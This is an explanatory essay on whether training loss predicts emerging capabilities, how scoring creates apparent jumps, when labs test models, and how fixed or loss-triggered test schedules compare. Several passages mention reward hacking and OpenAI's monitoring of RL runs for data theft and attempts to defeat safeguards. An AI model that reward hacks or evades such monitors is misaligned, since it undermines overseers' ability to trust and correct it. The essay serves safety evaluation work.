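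The link from loss to ability is less certain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve sets of questions. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems, scores were no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

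Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, because a small model trained for longer can outperform a larger one.

A monitor that looks for sudden drops in loss would miss a threshold of this kind, because the loss curve does not change shape as it passes 2.2. A developer who knew the threshold could start testing at 2.3. But someone would first have to train a model to a loss below 2.2 to discover the threshold, because the coming rise can't be predicted from the scores of models with higher losses.

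Different abilities can also have different loss thresholds. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models learned to resume sequences that had appeared earlier in their input. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but most sizes gained a given ability at about the same loss. That loss was about 0.065 for one ability and slightly above 0.1 for another.

The relationship between loss and ability seems to depend on keeping the training data fixed. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this relationship holds across changes in architecture, training settings and how a model splits text into tokens, if the pretraining data stay the same. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute but on different data can perform differently.

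*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it jumped, got worse, changed direction, was very noisy or showed no trend. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On a set of conversational questions, models trained on one collection of web text seemed better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Some of the irregularity may come from the experiments, though. One set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in a group of models with similar losses, but more of one in a group with a wider range.

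Whether a model learns a skill also depends partly on chance. Some of the smaller Pythia models never learned to copy a string of digits, although other runs of the same size did. These runs usually end with nearly the same loss. Zhao and colleagues (2026), cited by Baherwani and colleagues, found that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the random seed. This can be consistent with the results on exam questions, because an exam score averages over many questions and can follow the loss closely even if models learn the individual skills at random times.

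Forecasts improve when they use more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a language model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped formula. This average does not show how well the network predicts sudden jumps, because scores that hardly change are easy to forecast and can keep the average low.

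### Jumps that come from scoring

Some sudden jumps in test scores come from all-or-nothing scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right to succeed. If it gets each step right independently with probability $q$, it succeeds with probability $q^{20}$, and its cross-entropy loss per step is $-\ln q$.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | Loss per step |
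|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.01 |

On a test with 100 such tasks, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.6 or 0.7 would usually score zero. As its per-step accuracy increased from 0.8 to 0.95, its success rate would rise from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent. Someone who saw only the overall score might think the model had suddenly acquired the ability, although its accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

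In this example, the loss on the task falls throughout while the test score stays flat, and the developers can see the progress by counting correct steps. But during latent progress on a loss plateau, the loss on the task is itself flat, and counting correct steps usually helps little.

A jump caused by scoring can still matter for safety. If all 20 steps of a cyberattack have to work, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.8 is of little use to an attacker, while one with 0.95 could be very useful. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes may become useful at a lower per-step accuracy.

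Scoring does not explain every jump. To check their thresholds on the exam questions, Du and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which also stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. They did not apply this check to the math word problems, where the argument about multiple steps fits best.

They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. It began to improve before the threshold, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models were learning the answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is better, even though neither model's probabilities give any information about which option is correct.

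The jumps in the Pythia models are also hard to attribute to how answers were scored, because each answer was a single token and that token's probability jumped too.

### What prompts developers to test

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on when to test models for dangerous capabilities or report on them. The triggers are planned releases, elapsed time, the stage of development, and evidence that a model has become more capable, but not training loss.

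Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires a Risk Report with capability test results every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These deadlines apply to publishing analyses, not to testing checkpoints during training.

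OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organized mainly around deployments. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only employees will use it, and smaller updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable. Each covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. A score above a preset level means the model may have a dangerous capability. An internal safety committee can then ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

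The framework also allows for earlier tests. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint during development" to test. The framework does not specify how many checkpoints to test or how far apart they should be.

OpenAI's rule used to be more specific. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes an earlier commitment to test at every doubling of effective compute during training, which counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation.

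Compute still helps determine which models the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law. The framework's scope depends on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI may assess risks at any point in a model's life, and it runs automated tests before deployment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do.

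Frontier AI safety policies commonly specify when developers should test their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded in September that the model had reached that threshold.

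Developers may test more often than their policies require. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes how Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist objects that if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, the released model will pass whether or not they have solved the underlying problem. This objection is about tests for misaligned behaviour. A test that records when a capability appears has the same weakness only if developers use its results to change the training.

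### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss is less useful once pretraining is over. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with little data and compute, so a test schedule based on total compute could miss the change. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls for more frequent automated tests because advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

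Developers can still track the loss during supervised fine-tuning, but that loss covers a narrow set of examples, and a monitor based on it performed poorly in Nghiem and colleagues' emergent misalignment experiments.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader gives each one a reward. Engineers usually watch the average reward, which can have long plateaus of its own. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average reward is then $p$. Let a single adjustable number $z$ determine this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the model trains on correct answers with cross-entropy, gradient flow gives

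$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)^2$$

If it instead follows the gradient of the average reward, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

with time measured in units of 1 divided by the learning rate. The extra factor of $p$ makes learning very slow when success is rare. Starting from a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the model takes about 8 units of time to reach 50 per cent with cross-entropy and about 1,013 with reward. Halfway through the longer wait, its success rate has only doubled, to 0.2 per cent. At the start, the growth has the same form as that of a mode in a linear network with very many layers.

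Even with 1,000 attempts per training step, an engineer would have to distinguish an average of one success from an average of two. This calculation uses an extremely simple model, and practical methods often shorten the wait by rescaling rewards so that rare successes have more effect. But a flat reward near zero is still poor evidence that nothing is changing.

All-or-nothing grading can also hide progress. If a model gets a reward only for completing all 20 steps of a task, its per-step accuracy can rise from 0.6 to 0.7 while its average reward stays below 0.001. A grader that gave credit for individual steps would show the improvement.

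A rise in reward can also be misleading, because the model may be reward hacking, which OpenAI describes as finding ways to get high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. A monitor that flagged every rise as a new capability would then raise a false alarm, although developers would still want to know about the hacking. And reward can stay nearly flat while a model's abilities on other tasks improve, if the model already solves almost all its training tasks.

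OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during reinforcement learning for behaviour such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. The system might catch a model misusing a new ability, but it is not designed to detect when the ability first appears.

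OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

### Fixed schedules and loss triggers

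Suppose a developer saves and tests a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, and a capability appears at step 43,000 with a visible drop in the loss. On this schedule, the developer finds it at step 50,000, which is 7,000 steps after it appeared. A loss monitor could trigger a test soon after the drop, provided the developer saved an extra checkpoint. If the capability is too small a part of the average loss to cause a visible drop, the developer still finds it only at step 50,000.

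Extra checkpoints from before the drop would also help the developer find out when the capability appeared. The developer could keep a short rolling history of checkpoints and delete each one unless the monitor raised an alarm.

If a developer tests at equal intervals and a capability is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay in detecting it is half an interval plus the time needed to run the test. If the developer tests at every doubling of compute, the intervals grow during the run. For a model of fixed size, the next test after 4 trillion tokens would be at 8 trillion.

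*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that developers should check models at closely spaced levels of training compute. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another important capability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. By this argument, OpenAI's rule of checking at every doubling of compute was safer than the wider spacing Anthropic used at the time.

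A rule that orders a test whenever the loss falls by a fixed percentage can leave even larger gaps. Consider a model of fixed size whose loss follows

$$L = 1.8 + 0.4\,d^{-0.3}$$

where $d$ is the number of training tokens in trillions. If the developer tests it at 1 trillion tokens and then after every further 3 per cent fall in the loss, the next tests come at about 1.8, 3.7, 8.9 and 27.7 trillion tokens. The last gap is a threefold increase in data. The loss falls more and more slowly as training continues, but dangerous capabilities need not become rarer at the same rate.

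Using a loss alarm to add tests to a fixed schedule is therefore safer than using it to replace the schedule. The alarm can prompt an earlier test, but scheduled tests should still go ahead on time when the loss is flat.

Scheduled tests can also give advance warning if they measure partial progress. Suppose per-step accuracy on the 20-step task is 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 in three consecutive tests. The success rate on the whole task is only 12 per cent at the third test, but another improvement of the same size would triple it to 36 per cent. The developer could begin preparing safeguards before then. Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards starts when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding that it has.

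Partial scores give developers no early warning of an ability that appears between two checkpoints without any earlier rise in those scores, as copying did in the Pythia models. To detect such an ability sooner, developers would need to test more often during training or track an internal change that reliably precedes it.
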